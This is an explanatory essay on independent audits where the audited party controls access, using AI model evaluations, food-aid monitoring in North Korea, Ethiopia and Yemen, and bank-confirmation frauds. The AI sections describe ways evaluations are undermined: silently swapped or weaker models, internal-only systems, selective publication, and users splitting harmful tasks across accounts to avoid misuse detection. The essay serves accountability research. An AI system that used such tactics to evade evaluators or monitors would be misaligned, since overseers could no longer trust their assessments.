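# Independent auditing when the audited party controls access to what is audited

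## What an audit depends on and where a gatekeeper can interfere

In an independent audit, an outside person or body checks an organisation's claims or conduct for people who cannot do so themselves. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, regulators on audits of factory emissions and donors on audits of food aid. Governments and customers have begun to ask for audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Auditors rarely own what they examine, so they have to ask for keys, ledgers, site visits, time with staff or logins. The organisation under audit often decides whether to grant these requests, so even an honest and competent audit can mislead.

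Suppose an inspector goes to count deliveries of donated food, and the official in charge of the deliveries chooses which villages she visits. She finds every sack in place and reports this accurately, but the donor learns almost nothing about the villages she didn't visit.

American policy in the late 1990s ruled out food aid that could not be adequately monitored, and the UN's World Food Program had procedures for monitoring its aid to North Korea. According to *Foreign Assistance* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the North Korean government controlled the distribution of the food, denied monitors full access to the distribution chain and supplied no reports on how the food was used. The Program therefore could not be certain that its own reporting was accurate. Trevor Rowe, a spokesman for the Program, responded in an article archived by Global Policy Forum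 that none of this was new and that access had expanded considerably in recent years. Both accounts may well be true, but the government still decided how much access the monitors had.

### The parties

Accountants treat an audit as a relationship between three parties. In the terms of ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, a "responsible party" (the audited party) runs an operation or supplies information, a "practitioner" (the auditor) examines it, and "users" rely on the result. An auditor that tests AI systems is usually called an evaluator. Under the framework summarised in ICAEW's *The five elements*, an engagement counts as assurance only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party, so a check that an organisation commissions only for its own use is advice.

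A gatekeeper is whoever can grant, limit or refuse the auditor's access to the evidence. This is usually the audited party or an authority allied with it. One body can be both auditor and audited party. The World Food Program monitored the deliveries and was itself under review by GAO, while the North Korean government controlled access for both. Company lawyers use "gatekeeper" in nearly the opposite sense. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, follows a long tradition of calling the auditor the gatekeeper, because an auditor who withholds a signature can keep a dishonest company out of the capital markets.

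According to ICAEW, the practitioner determines the nature, timing and extent of the procedures, and ensures suitable access to people and information when agreeing the engagement. A gatekeeper can take over those decisions.

### Five control points

A gatekeeper can first interfere when the auditor is chosen and paid, before any evidence changes hands. A house seller who hires the surveyor on the buyer's behalf can avoid surveyors known for finding damp. Under professional rules, ICAEW notes, either side may engage the practitioner, so long as the practitioner's independence stands up to assessment. In AI, the company normally chooses the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and company payments and who work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. The paper proposes much deeper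 audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and several of its 48 authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits. That is a reason for some caution about its recommendations, but less so about its description of the evaluators' working conditions.

Entry means what the auditor may see, when, and for how long. Advance notice gives the audited party time to hide problems. In IPS's *NORTH KOREA* (2011), a report from the news agency Inter Press Service, an aid worker said that foreign agencies had to give seven days' notice of any visit, which was "enough time to cover up evidence". An American official told Fox News that visits required six days' notice, that there were no surprise inspections, and that local people were warned before visitors came, often by loudspeaker. Both sources were anonymous, so the details should be treated with some caution, but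 the accounts agree on the substance. The main problem for AI evaluators is usually too little time. Brundage and colleagues report that assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often only days, and that evaluators who get access before a product's launch seldom get it more than a few weeks ahead.

Even an auditor who has been given access sees mostly the evidence that the audited party selects. For example, a taxpayer might bring one box of genuine receipts to the tax office and leave another at home. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the task of confirming that nothing important is missing. This is harder than checking any single document, because an omission leaves no document to check. An AI company might let evaluators run any test they can devise on its public product while running a more capable system only inside the company.

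Authenticity means that the item the auditor examines is the one actually in use. A garage could get around a roadworthiness test by putting a wreck's number plates on a well-kept car and sending that car instead. In North Korea, according to a Fox News report on an internal audit of the World Food Program, government staff seconded to the Program helped run its computer networks and databases. That finding does not prove that anyone altered a record, but it does weaken the records as independent evidence. AI evaluators face a less sinister version of this problem. Brundage and colleagues list providers that, without telling anyone, switch to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are overloaded, and updates that arrive halfway through an evaluation and invalidate the earlier results.

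An audited company can also mislead readers without falsifying anything, by publishing an auditor's favourable findings and withholding the critical ones. Contracts between AI companies and evaluators settle publication rights, but outsiders rarely see these contracts, and some companies mention outside testing without naming the tester. Confidentiality also makes published results harder to check. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering", without intending an insult, for an audit in which the auditor reads private material and publishes a conclusion that relies on facts the report does not state. Readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement, and also trust that the company did not trim the evidence or the wording before publication.

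Just one of the five can spoil an audit. A regulator might appoint the evaluator by lottery, pay the bill, allow unlimited time and guarantee publication, and the evaluator could still end up testing a model that no customer uses.

### A lenient auditor and a blocked one

Most writing about failed audits concerns auditors who had a motive to go easy on the client. Langenbucher sets out the standard theory that auditors serve many clients over many years and so build a reputation worth more than anything they could gain by covering for one of them. This incentive can fail in several ways. Fees from a single client may outweigh the wider reputation, particularly when the auditor also sells that client consulting. The market may never find out that the audit was bad. A firm close to closing or a partner close to retirement may have little reputation left to protect. Brundage and colleagues cite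 the energy company Enron as a catastrophe of this type, in which the auditor drew too much of its revenue from a few large clients.

A blocked auditor is willing to report whatever she finds, but she cannot see what she needs to examine. In *Reconceptualizing the Management–Auditor Relationship by Applying the General Partnership Contract*, Al-Adeem (2022) lists auditors' dependence on clients for money and their dependence on clients for information as separate obstacles to neutral judgement.

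An auditor can be financially independent of a gatekeeper and still be denied access. GAO neither took nor expected fees from North Korea. When it set out to review a second American aid project there, its staff sent two letters requesting visas and held four telephone discussions with North Korean officials over four months, with endorsements from Congress and the executive branch. According to GAO's report on the project, *Foreign Assistance*, the North Korean government did not act on the requests. GAO's staff interviewed the project's managers and food monitors instead, and so relied heavily on the people whose work they were reviewing. Rules on fees, rotation or conflicts of interest would probably not have helped.

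*AS 3105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of American listed companies, sets out what an auditor can do when access is blocked. An auditor may give a clean opinion only after applying every procedure he or she considers necessary. Typical obstacles are a client's refusal to let the auditor watch a stock count or write directly to customers who owe the company money. If the gap is tolerable, the auditor can issue a qualified opinion, which vouches for the accounts "except for" the possible effects of whatever the missing evidence would have shown. If restrictions imposed by the client significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim, which means stating that he or she expresses no opinion.

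A disclaimer keeps readers from being falsely reassured, but it doesn't tell them what the auditor was unable to see. It also works only where the audited party badly wants the auditor's opinion. Langenbucher says that auditors' withholding cooperation works best where the law requires companies to obtain their approval, but AI companies mostly take part in outside testing by choice. Buck describes the dilemma this creates for anyone who grades them. If an assessor gives a company poor marks for secrecy, the company can tell its staff and the public that the assessor doesn't know what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded AI companies, rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. If the assessor makes a best guess instead, a company with something to hide does better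 by saying nothing.

The two faults can occur together, and one can make the other worse. The internal audit of the World Food Program found that visits had been blocked and that the Program had inflated the number of monitoring tours it made. In AI the two are more closely linked, because a company can reward an evaluator with access. An evaluator needs the company's goodwill to test the next model, and Brundage and colleagues see this as an implicit pressure to soften or avoid awkward findings, whoever pays the salaries. Some organisations can resist that pressure. Buck writes that losing its official relationships with AI companies would be unwelcome for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. It might threaten an evaluator whose whole business is testing unreleased models. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund would remove one motive for leniency but leave this one in place, and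 it would not change how much the evaluator can see.

### What the gatekeeper holds

A gatekeeper's power to interfere with an audit depends on how much it controls besides access. In food aid, a monitor can compare the warehouse count with the delivery records, and both with what families report having received. This comparison is useful when different parties supply the information. If one government runs the warehouses, keeps the delivery records and warns the families before the monitor arrives, the three sources may agree only because the government influenced them all.

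An AI audit examines the model and the machinery that runs it. A model that answers questions or writes software is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Companies save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and an evaluator can use a series of them to trace when an ability or a bad habit appeared. Compute means the chips and running time used for training, testing and everyday use. Auditors need a good deal of it for thorough testing, and a full record of how a company used its compute could expose a large training run that the company had not mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this use of records compute accounting and acknowledge that it is technically hard to do well.

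Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights private and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's output. The customer cannot tell for certain which version of the weights produced an answer, or which hidden instructions and filters the company has added. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can reveal abilities and risks that the final answer does not, and the company decides whether outsiders see it. Evaluators call their access black-box, grey-box or white-box, in increasing order of how much of the inside they can see. Companies that publish their weights give up control over access to the model, but they still control access to their internal records.

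For most purposes, an auditor can observe a service's users only through the company's logs, and some misuse is visible only there. Brundage and colleagues describe a tactic in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through several accounts. Researchers demonstrated this tactic before investigators found it in real use. Each account looks harmless by itself, so only someone who can see all of them can put the pieces together.

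Auditing AI differs from monitoring food aid in North Korea in ways that both help and hinder the auditor. AI users can complain in public, and an evaluator can open an ordinary account and test the product as any customer would, which no monitor in North Korea could do. But a model is harder to identify than a sack of rice, because two versions can look identical through an API and still behave differently on a critical request.

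### Why audited parties restrict access

Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access, and the risk of leaked weights is probably the most serious. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and the company cannot recall the copy. Training methods and internal tools are trade secrets, and a company may reasonably worry that an evaluator will be working for its competitors the following month. Security documents would help an attacker. In fields such as nuclear technology, even the model's answers may be too sensitive to share freely.

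Some limits come from the law. Privacy rules restrict who may look at certain datasets, probably including user conversations, and export controls can bar foreign nationals from seeing some information. China requires companies to store some data inside the country and to get government approval before sending it abroad, which complicates any remote audit from another country.

Audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit, which lasts from a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements, costs $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit based mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access and specialised technical checks might cost several million dollars a year. They consider all of these figures very uncertain. A company that lets auditors in also spends money and staff time that a rival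 can save by refusing.

A restriction limits what the auditor can see even when there is a good reason for it. Under AS 3105, a limit on the audit may rule out a clean opinion whether it was imposed by the client or by circumstances. Other industries have found ways to reduce the conflict between confidentiality and access. Companies planning a merger let small teams read confidential files in isolated "clean rooms" and keep those people away from competitive decisions, and financial auditors routinely see sensitive records. In one of a few early cases in AI, METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This allowed METR to check the passages the company had blacked out, but not documents the company never mentioned.

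## Monitoring aid when local authorities control the sites and the lists

Aid donors often pay for food in places that their own staff cannot safely reach. Many hire an outside firm to check the deliveries, a practice called third-party monitoring. The firm employs local people, who can travel more easily than a foreign official under armed guard. *The use of third-party monitoring in insecure contexts* (Sagmeister, Steets and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the business was worth around $200 million a year in Afghanistan alone. Hiring local monitors reduces the danger to the donor's staff but does much less to secure access, because whoever controls an area can turn back a local monitor as easily as a foreign one.

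The audited party is the organisation that delivers the food, usually a UN agency or a charity, but a ministry, district official or armed group often controls access. *Corruption in humanitarian assistance in conflict settings* (Jenkins, 2024) describes armed groups that control both access to local people and information about them, and that "tax" incoming aid.

Much of the evidence on third-party monitoring comes from interviews with people who work in the sector. Sagmeister and colleagues conducted 59 interviews for SAVE (Secure Access in Volatile Environments), a British-funded research programme. The interviews covered 34 agencies that used third-party monitors, 15 organisations that supplied them and four donors. The team did fieldwork in Afghanistan and in Turkey, the base for many agencies working in Syria, and relied mainly on documents for Somalia. *Data sharing and third-party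 monitoring in humanitarian response* (Diepeveen, Bryant and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the British think tank ODI, added 40 interviews focused on Somalia. Neither team interviewed aid recipients, and Diepeveen and colleagues could not read most of the monitors' reports. Both studies are therefore better evidence of how monitors work than of how much theft they miss.

### From contract to report

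A donor's first step, signing a contract with a monitoring firm, typically took two to four months, according to Sagmeister and colleagues, and many firms started recruiting field monitors only afterwards. Firms had a reason to exaggerate their access to win work, and many clients found that the firms could reach fewer places than promised. In Afghan provinces such as Helmand and Kandahar, only a few firms could truly claim access. An authority that decides which firms may work in its area can therefore influence which firm a donor chooses, even if it never sees the contract.

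The donor then gives the firm a list of sites, from which someone draws a sample. If the list came from local officials, they could have left places off it or added places that don't exist. The same goes for the list of families at each site.

Monitors in Somalia needed travel clearance from several levels of government, and a survey that covered several federal states could stall while each gave its approval. Monitoring firms told Sagmeister and colleagues that they also asked district authorities about security before a trip and, where possible, asked community elders for protection. These precautions are sensible, but they also warn the people in charge of the aid that someone is coming to check it.

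During the visit, the monitor counts sacks, takes photographs and compares what she sees with the delivery records. An official can hide problems beforehand or follow her around. Some monitoring firms in Syria gave the organisation under review only a few hours' notice. Sagmeister and colleagues advise against this unless everyone has agreed to unannounced visits, because partners who feel policed share less information. Their advice may be right for a monitor who wants to help improve a project, but for catching theft, a few hours' notice is surely better than the week that officials in North Korea reportedly had.

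The monitor also interviews recipients, often with a questionnaire on a phone. People who depend on further deliveries may not want to complain. The official who drew up the recipient list also determines whom she is likely to meet, because a sample drawn from the list will leave out any family he crossed off.

Finally, field monitors in Somalia often report to a Somali firm, which reports to an international firm, which reports to the donor. Few of the field monitors whom Diepeveen and colleagues interviewed knew what happened to their data. Donors were confident in the data but usually unsure how the monitors had collected it. Some host governments outside Somalia have helped commission the monitoring, which could let them ask for the raw answers.

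### Local knowledge and fear

When Sagmeister and colleagues asked aid agencies in Afghanistan to rate the credibility of their monitors' data out of ten, most answered between five and seven. Agencies working in Syria gave an average of seven. Almost all the agencies reported frequent irregularities, including data from areas the monitors had not visited. These are impressions, and probably generous ones, because an agency notices an invented visit only when other information contradicts it.

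The monitors with the most access are often those with the strongest local ties. Sagmeister and colleagues found some indications that these monitors were also the least likely to report corruption, because they feared losing access or getting hurt. One charity in Syria said that its monitors had become biased as they grew closer to the bakery owners who received its flour. In Somalia, a field monitor told Diepeveen and colleagues about being afraid to report local leaders who were siphoning off cash meant for aid recipients.

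Monitors' working conditions do not encourage them to be brave. One woman in Somalia had no employment card and a contract that covered only her days of work and her pay. Another did not dare turn down a dangerous assignment because she expected the firm to pass her over for the next. All but one of the monitoring firms interviewed for SAVE had experienced kidnappings, killings or threats of them. In *Third Party Monitoring in Volatile Environments*, Kelly and Gaarder, evaluators at the World Bank, asked what a donor owes a monitor who is identified, detained or killed, but had no settled answer.

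An August 2026 brief from the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre, written with the campaign group Transparency International, reviews the published research on these risks. It lists bribery, collusion, extortion and falsified findings, and traces many of them to how monitoring is set up, particularly monitors' dependence on local go-betweens and incentives for positive reports. Because it relies on existing research, the brief can't establish how common these abuses are. According to the brief, evidence on which safeguards prevent corruption also remains limited.

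Monitoring firms can still be useful. A donor's representative told Sagmeister and colleagues that the firms had reduced fraud in the Somalia response. In Afghanistan, the World Food Program (WFP) used 108 outside monitors to cover 33 provinces and made random spot checks to confirm that they had visited their assigned sites. Agencies that tracked monitors by GPS, or asked for location-stamped photographs of them at the site, had more confidence in the data. Such a photograph is good evidence that the monitor reached the village, but it can't show whether people there felt free to talk.

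### What closed sites do to the arithmetic

Suppose a donor supplies 1,000 distribution sites and officials divert food at 200 of them. A monitor who can visit any site picks 30 at random. The chance that the first site has no diversion is 800 in 1,000. If it has none, the chance that the second has none either is 799 in 999, and so on. Multiplying the 30 fractions gives her about a 0.1% chance of missing the diversion completely. On average, 20% of the sites in her sample will have diversion, which matches the true rate.

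Now suppose the authority closes 150 of the bad sites and says the roads are unsafe. The monitor must choose her 30 from the remaining 850, of which 50 are bad. On average, 5.9% of the sites she visits will be bad (50 in 850), and about 16% of the time she will find no bad sites.

A larger sample makes it harder to miss the diversion completely but does not correct the estimate. A monitor who makes 100 visits would find no diversion only about 0.2% of the time, but her estimate would still average 5.9%, and she would be more confident in the wrong number. If the authority keeps her out of all 200 sites where aid is diverted, she can inspect every one of the other 800 and find no diversion.

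A monitor who is kept out of some sites can still report honestly if she states what those sites might contain. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, and she has inspected the 850 open ones and found 50 bad. The true rate is 5% if all 150 closed sites are good, and 20% if they are all bad, because the total is then 200. Without further assumptions, she can say only that the rate lies between 5% and 20%.

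More generally, let *c* be the share of sites that the authority has closed and *d* the share of open sites that divert food. The share of all sites that divert food is then between (1 − *c*)*d* and (1 − *c*)*d* + *c*. The width of this range is *c*, however carefully she inspects the open sites. In this example the true share is at the top of the range, because the authority closed only sites that divert food.

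A monitor who visits only a sample of the open sites must also allow for chance. If she visits 30 of the 850 open sites and all 30 are clean, she can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 80 of the 850 are bad. Counting all 150 closed sites as bad too raises the upper limit to about 230 of the 1,000 sites, or 23%. "No diversion found at any site visited" and "diversion at up to 23% of sites" would both be accurate summaries of the same trip, but a donor would react to them very differently.

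These limits are often too wide to help much. If the authority closes half the country, the range is at least 50 percentage points wide. The calculation also assumes that the total of 1,000 sites is correct, but an authority that writes the list can leave off a site, and the monitor then won't know the site exists.

### When a refusal counts as evidence

Treating every closed site as bad can be reasonable. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know more than their buyers. Their argument is usually called unravelling.

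Imagine five districts that divert 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their food. Each knows its own rate, can prove it by letting a monitor in, and wants the donor to think as well of it as possible. If they all refuse the monitor, the donor assumes each diverts the average, 20%. The districts at 0% and 10% look better if they let the monitor in, so they do. The three that still refuse average 30%, so the district at 20% lets the monitor in too. The remaining two average 35%, which gives the district at 30% a reason to do the same. Only the worst district still refuses, and the donor can infer that it diverts 40%.

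This works only if the donor knows that each district could have provided the evidence. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that when the evidence may not exist, a party hiding bad news can pass for one that has no evidence to give. In a war, for example, a district may refuse a visit because of real fighting.

A refusal is stronger evidence of diversion when honest districts rarely refuse. Suppose that 20 districts in 100 divert food and refuse visits 90% of the time, while the 80 honest ones refuse 30% of the time because of fighting. On average, 18 diverting districts and 24 honest ones will refuse. A refusal should therefore raise the donor's estimate of the probability that a district is diverting food from 20% to 43%, which justifies a closer look but isn't proof. If honest districts refused only 1% of the time, the probability would rise to 96%.

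A refusal is also weaker evidence of concealment when an honest authority might have reason to refuse, such as protecting troop positions or not trusting foreigners with its citizens' personal details. The donor can rule out some excuses by offering another date or route, or by asking a separate source whether the road is really closed. Recording refusals also helps, since a pattern is harder to explain away than a single case. The same reasoning supports publishing the requests that an AI company refuses.

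Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that being suspected leaves a party worse off. A donor responding to a famine may send food regardless of what it suspects, and an authority that expects this can refuse visits without penalty.

### Ethiopia: who wrote the lists

USAID, then the US government's main aid agency, committed more than $3.3 billion in humanitarian aid to Ethiopia in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. For much of that time, Ethiopia's federal government was at war with forces from the northern region of Tigray. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025), officials adopted a "no regrets" approach in September 2021, meaning they would expand the aid to prevent a famine even though they could not monitor it adequately.

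USAID relied mostly on regular online meetings with its two main partners, WFP and the American charity Catholic Relief Services. The partners largely chose what to discuss, and one USAID employee said the meetings gave staff "rose-colored glasses". Only three officials managed the 15 food contracts, worth $1.4 billion, and one of them handled ten of these and 30 contracts for other kinds of aid.

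USAID had 17 third-party monitors elsewhere in Africa and in the Middle East, but it never completed the required assessment of whether it needed one in Ethiopia. Planning to hire a monitor could take three to nine months, and hiring one could take up to 18 more. Some officials thought the war might be over by then, while another admitted to having "dragged our feet".

A monitor would in any case have had trouble checking the lists. According to an internal WFP audit (2025), before the scandal regional governments chose the households, registered them, set the distribution dates and told WFP how much food to send. WFP received the total number of recipients but knew little about who they were, and it gave the food to local authorities to distribute. Community leaders often collected the rations for a whole group and divided them by their own criteria. WFP used its own third-party monitors,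 but nobody, including them, had an independent list of the intended recipients.

The two sides in the war signed a peace agreement in November 2022. USAID staff resumed regular visits to Tigray in February 2023, and in March they found evidence of widespread diversion. On further trips, they found it in six of the country's 11 regions and one of its two chartered cities. USAID stopped food aid to Tigray on 3 May and to the whole country on 7 June, and WFP suspended its food distributions the same month. WFP's head, Cindy McCain, said in Devex's *Not on my watch* that most of the diversion had happened in December and January and that WFP had discovered it only "much later".

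Who took the food is still partly disputed. Aid workers told the Associated Press (AP) that senior government officials were selling it, and Addis Standard (2023), an Ethiopian news outlet, obtained an internal donor memo that described "a country-wide diversion scheme". WFP's investigators later examined three regions and found no evidence that its employees or partner organisations had run a large scheme to divert food before distribution. They did find that recipients had resold a good deal of the food.

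These accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to WFP's auditors, the investigators' remit excludes cases in which local authorities or community leaders appear responsible, so the investigators could not clear the government. Donated wheat on a market stall is also ambiguous evidence, because a thief may have sold it, or a recipient may have traded it for soap and the money to mill the rest.

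WFP may also have had a reason to keep quiet. Reuters' *UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted* cites sources who said WFP had ignored earlier diversion because it feared the government would let fewer aid trucks into Tigray. An Ethiopian relief official denied that the government would have done this. If the sources are right, the government did not need to threaten WFP, because WFP already knew that the government controlled the road.

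Four months into the suspension, USAID resumed food aid to about one million refugees in Ethiopia after the government agreed to leave the dispatch, storage and distribution of their food to others. Aid to the rest of the country resumed on 14 November 2023 for a one-year trial. An aid official quoted in Martin Plaut's *U.S. resumes assistance to Ethiopia after intense negotiations over corruption* (2023) said that the government would no longer guard the warehouses or draw up the lists. Each household received a photo identity card, and one person could no longer collect food for a group of families. USAID said that the government had promised its staff and its third-party monitors unimpeded access to a wide range of sites.

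Under the new system, charities working for WFP drew up a first list of households, using criteria agreed in community workshops. WFP checked the list with local contacts and by going door to door, and redid the selection wherever wrongful inclusions or omissions exceeded 15% of eligible households. In the first phase it registered 1.7 million households, or about 10.2 million people.

The government still leads decisions about which areas need food, and its data are the main evidence for them, so officials who can no longer add a household to the list may still be able to favour a district. The new controls also did not fully cover school meals and nutrition programmes, which served about 40% of WFP's recipients in 2024. The auditors also found weaknesses in the registration data. As many as seven data collectors had shared one device in a single day, which makes it harder to trace who entered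 what.

### Yemen: who holds the register

WFP had tried earlier to gain control of recipient lists in Yemen, with less success. The Houthi movement has held the capital, Sanaa, and much of the populous north since the mid-2010s. Jenkins cites a WFP estimate that at least 10% of its deliveries in Yemen went to support the Houthis instead of hungry people. He also notes that humanitarian aid made up 46% of the resources flowing into the country in 2019, which helps explain why control over its distribution mattered so much.

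In December 2018, WFP publicly accused a local partner linked to the Houthi education ministry of fraud and said local officials had falsified records and interfered in the choice of recipients. WFP wanted to register people by their fingerprints, irises and faces to prevent double claims and remove invented names from the lists. The Houthi authorities objected to WFP's control of the data, which they said would break Yemeni law.

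The objection had some basis, though it may have been self-serving. Diepeveen and colleagues recall that when the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, people carrying out reprisals obtained a detailed biometric registry. Biometric data that UN agencies collected on Rohingya refugees also later reached the government of Myanmar, which had driven them out. An honest authority could have refused WFP's request because of such risks, so the refusal was weaker evidence of theft than it would have been if registration were safe. WFP's findings about the falsified records were much stronger evidence.

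In June 2019, WFP suspended general food aid to about 850,000 people in the city of Sanaa. It continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. The two sides agreed on registration that August, and distributions resumed.

The agreement did not settle who would decide which people received food. In December 2023, WFP paused general food distributions throughout Houthi-held areas. It was short of money and wanted to cut the number of recipients from 9.5 million to 6.5 million by concentrating on the neediest, but it could not agree with the authorities on how.

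The outcomes may have differed partly because of the scale of the pressure, though it is hard to be sure from only two cases. In Ethiopia, the largest donor and the main UN agency stopped most food aid nationwide at nearly the same time, and the government had just ended a war. WFP's first suspension in Yemen covered one city, controlled by an authority that was still at war.

### What worked and who paid

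The evidence is strongest for in-person visits. USAID staff found the diversion within about a month of resuming regular trips to Tigray, after well over a year of remote meetings had failed to reveal it. The USAID Office of Inspector General concluded that better monitoring would probably have exposed it sooner. Visits need to be repeated because conditions and officials change. Back-checks, in which a second team returns to some of the same places, also give the first team a reason to be honest.

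Independent registration addresses a problem that visits alone can't solve, because a monitor needs a trustworthy list to check against. Donors, partner charities and the senior UN official in Ethiopia all gave WFP's auditors good reports of the reforms. Government officials agreed but worried that the new selection process would miss people in need. These opinions don't measure theft, though, and nobody seems to have compared diversion rates before and after the reforms. Families also kept selling part of their food, as one would expect when they had no other way to pay for medicine or transport.

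Direct contact with recipients is promising but less well tested. Some donors in Somalia set up call centres to take complaints and ask how deliveries were going. A phone call bypasses the official who controls access to the site, unless the only numbers available come from that official's list. Recipients evidently have problems to report, since in a 2022 survey cited by Jenkins, only 36% agreed that aid reached those who needed it most.

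The organisations delivering aid can also be a useful source of information. Between 2015 and 2019, the Inspector General received 358 allegations of fraud, theft and similar abuses in aid to Syria and four nearby countries, and 47% of them came from organisations carrying out USAID projects. What an audited party volunteers is worth using, but USAID erred in Ethiopia by having so little other information.

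Suspending aid got the Ethiopian government to give up control in about five months, after years of working around it had failed to. Recipients suffered most of the harm. When aid to refugees resumed, 20.1 million Ethiopians who relied on food aid were still without it, according to AP's *US resumes some food aid deliveries to Ethiopia after assistance was halted* (2023). In an article carried as Martin Plaut's *USAID cuts food aid supporting millions of Ethiopians* (2023), Haftu Hagos, a father of five who had fled his home in western Tigray, told a reporter in June that his family had received nothing for five months. "We are dying and in desperate need of help," he said. His wife had miscarried because of malnutrition. The five months began before the suspension, so the diversion, the delays and the donors' response may all have contributed.

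Donors can reduce this harm by suspending only part of their aid. *UN suspends food assistance as Ethiopia wrestles with aid diversions* (Global Issues, 2023) reported that WFP continued school meals and nutrition programmes for children and pregnant and breastfeeding women. USAID restarted refugee aid as soon as the government had met the conditions for that part of the programme, without waiting for a national agreement. But a smaller suspension puts less pressure on the authority, as WFP may have found in Sanaa.

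WFP's Ethiopia office estimated in June 2024 that the reforms had added $88.9 million to its costs, and that 71% of that was the recurring cost of using charities instead of regional governments. Monitoring costs less. Sagmeister and colleagues reported estimates of $2,000 to $4,000 per monitoring visit in Afghanistan, and donors there and elsewhere said they spent 3% to 5% of their budgets on third-party monitoring.

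Agreeing on access before the food arrives could probably prevent some of the harm caused by suspending aid. *Public International Organizations* (USAID Office of Inspector General, 2025), a review of lessons from the office's work on UN bodies, attributes delays in Ethiopia to unclear contract terms about monitoring and calls for well-defined requirements, responsibilities and timelines. A contract could list the sites open to inspection, set a maximum notice period and specify which deliveries will stop if access is refused. That would give the local authority a reason to allow visits while aid is still arriving, although the donor would have to be willing to stop deliveries during a famine.

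Auditors may not get access even when it has been promised. In May 2025, WFP's own auditors planned to visit Tigray, where USAID had first found the diversion. New restrictions on travel to the north came into force on the day their mission began, and they went to two other regions instead.

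## Bank confirmations and independent custody in financial auditing

An aid monitor who distrusts the local authority often has nobody else to ask, but a company's auditor can usually ask the bank, which holds most of the company's cash and keeps its own records. In a procedure called confirmation, the auditor picks an account and a date and writes to the bank for the balance. The client must authorize the request, because banks keep customers' accounts confidential. The bank replies to the auditor, who compares the reply with the client's books.

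A bank's reply to an auditor is useful because the bank did not write the client's books and usually gains little by vouching for them. But if the reply passes through the client's hands, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the client wrote it. Confirming balances on different dates can also count the same money twice. If an auditor checks one bank's balance on Monday and another's on Wednesday, the client can move a million dollars from the first to the second on Tuesday, and both banks will truthfully confirm holding it.

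### Three sets of missing money

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat held €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2003) against the company, neither the account nor the money existed. Bonlat's auditors had relied on a forged bank confirmation when they certified its accounts. According to Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures*, the forgers used a scanner, scissors and glue.

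According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, the wider fraud ran from at least 1997 to December 2003. By the end, Parmalat was reporting debts of €6.4 billion when it owed at least €14.3 billion. In 2001, investors asked why a company with so much cash kept borrowing. Parmalat replied that its chief financial officer had confirmed that most of the cash was in high-quality investments. The officer later admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented.

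In November 2003 Deloitte, Parmalat's main auditor, refused to sign off the group's half-year accounts, partly because of doubts about another investment in the Cayman Islands. The following month, the Italian market regulator had Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian firm, investigate the Bank of America account, according to *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005). The bank answered on 17 December that Bonlat had no account there, the trade magazine CFO reported in *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*. Parmalat filed for bankruptcy a week later.

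The SEC's complaints do not state how the forged letter reached the auditor, so Parmalat is better evidence of what a genuine reply can reveal than of how a false one gets through. The auditor may not have been deceived at all, since Ferrarini and Giudici report allegations that two Grant Thornton partners knew of the frauds and suggested creating Bonlat. Italian law required companies to change auditors every nine years, but Grant Thornton could go on auditing the new subsidiary, which would keep the fictitious assets out of Deloitte's sight. If the allegations are true, stricter rules about who posts a letter would have made little difference.

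The route of the bank confirmation letter mattered at Peregrine Financial Group, an Iowa futures broker that had to keep its customers' money separate from its own. Its owner and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, claimed that the customers' account at U.S. Bank held more than $200 million. According to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), the American futures regulator's lawsuit against the bank, the account had averaged about $15.7 million since May 2005. Wasendorf took more than $215 million over two decades and defrauded more than 24,000 customers.

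Wasendorf intercepted the bank's mail by renting a post office box and passing it off as the bank's address. The CFTC (2013) described the scheme when it barred Peregrine's auditor, an accountant who practised alone. She let Peregrine's staff prepare the confirmation request and identify the recipient, then mailed the form in the envelope they gave her. It went to Wasendorf's box, and he forged a bank employee's signature on the reply. The auditor may have believed she controlled the process because she mailed the request herself, but she had let the client supply the address.

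Wasendorf also fooled the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. In May 2011 an employee of the bank filled in the Association's confirmation form with the true balance of $7.1 million and returned it. She also gave a copy to Wasendorf, who changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent it to the Association. According to the CFTC, the Association was thus sent two balances for the same account that differed by more than $211 million, and the fraud continued for another 14 months.

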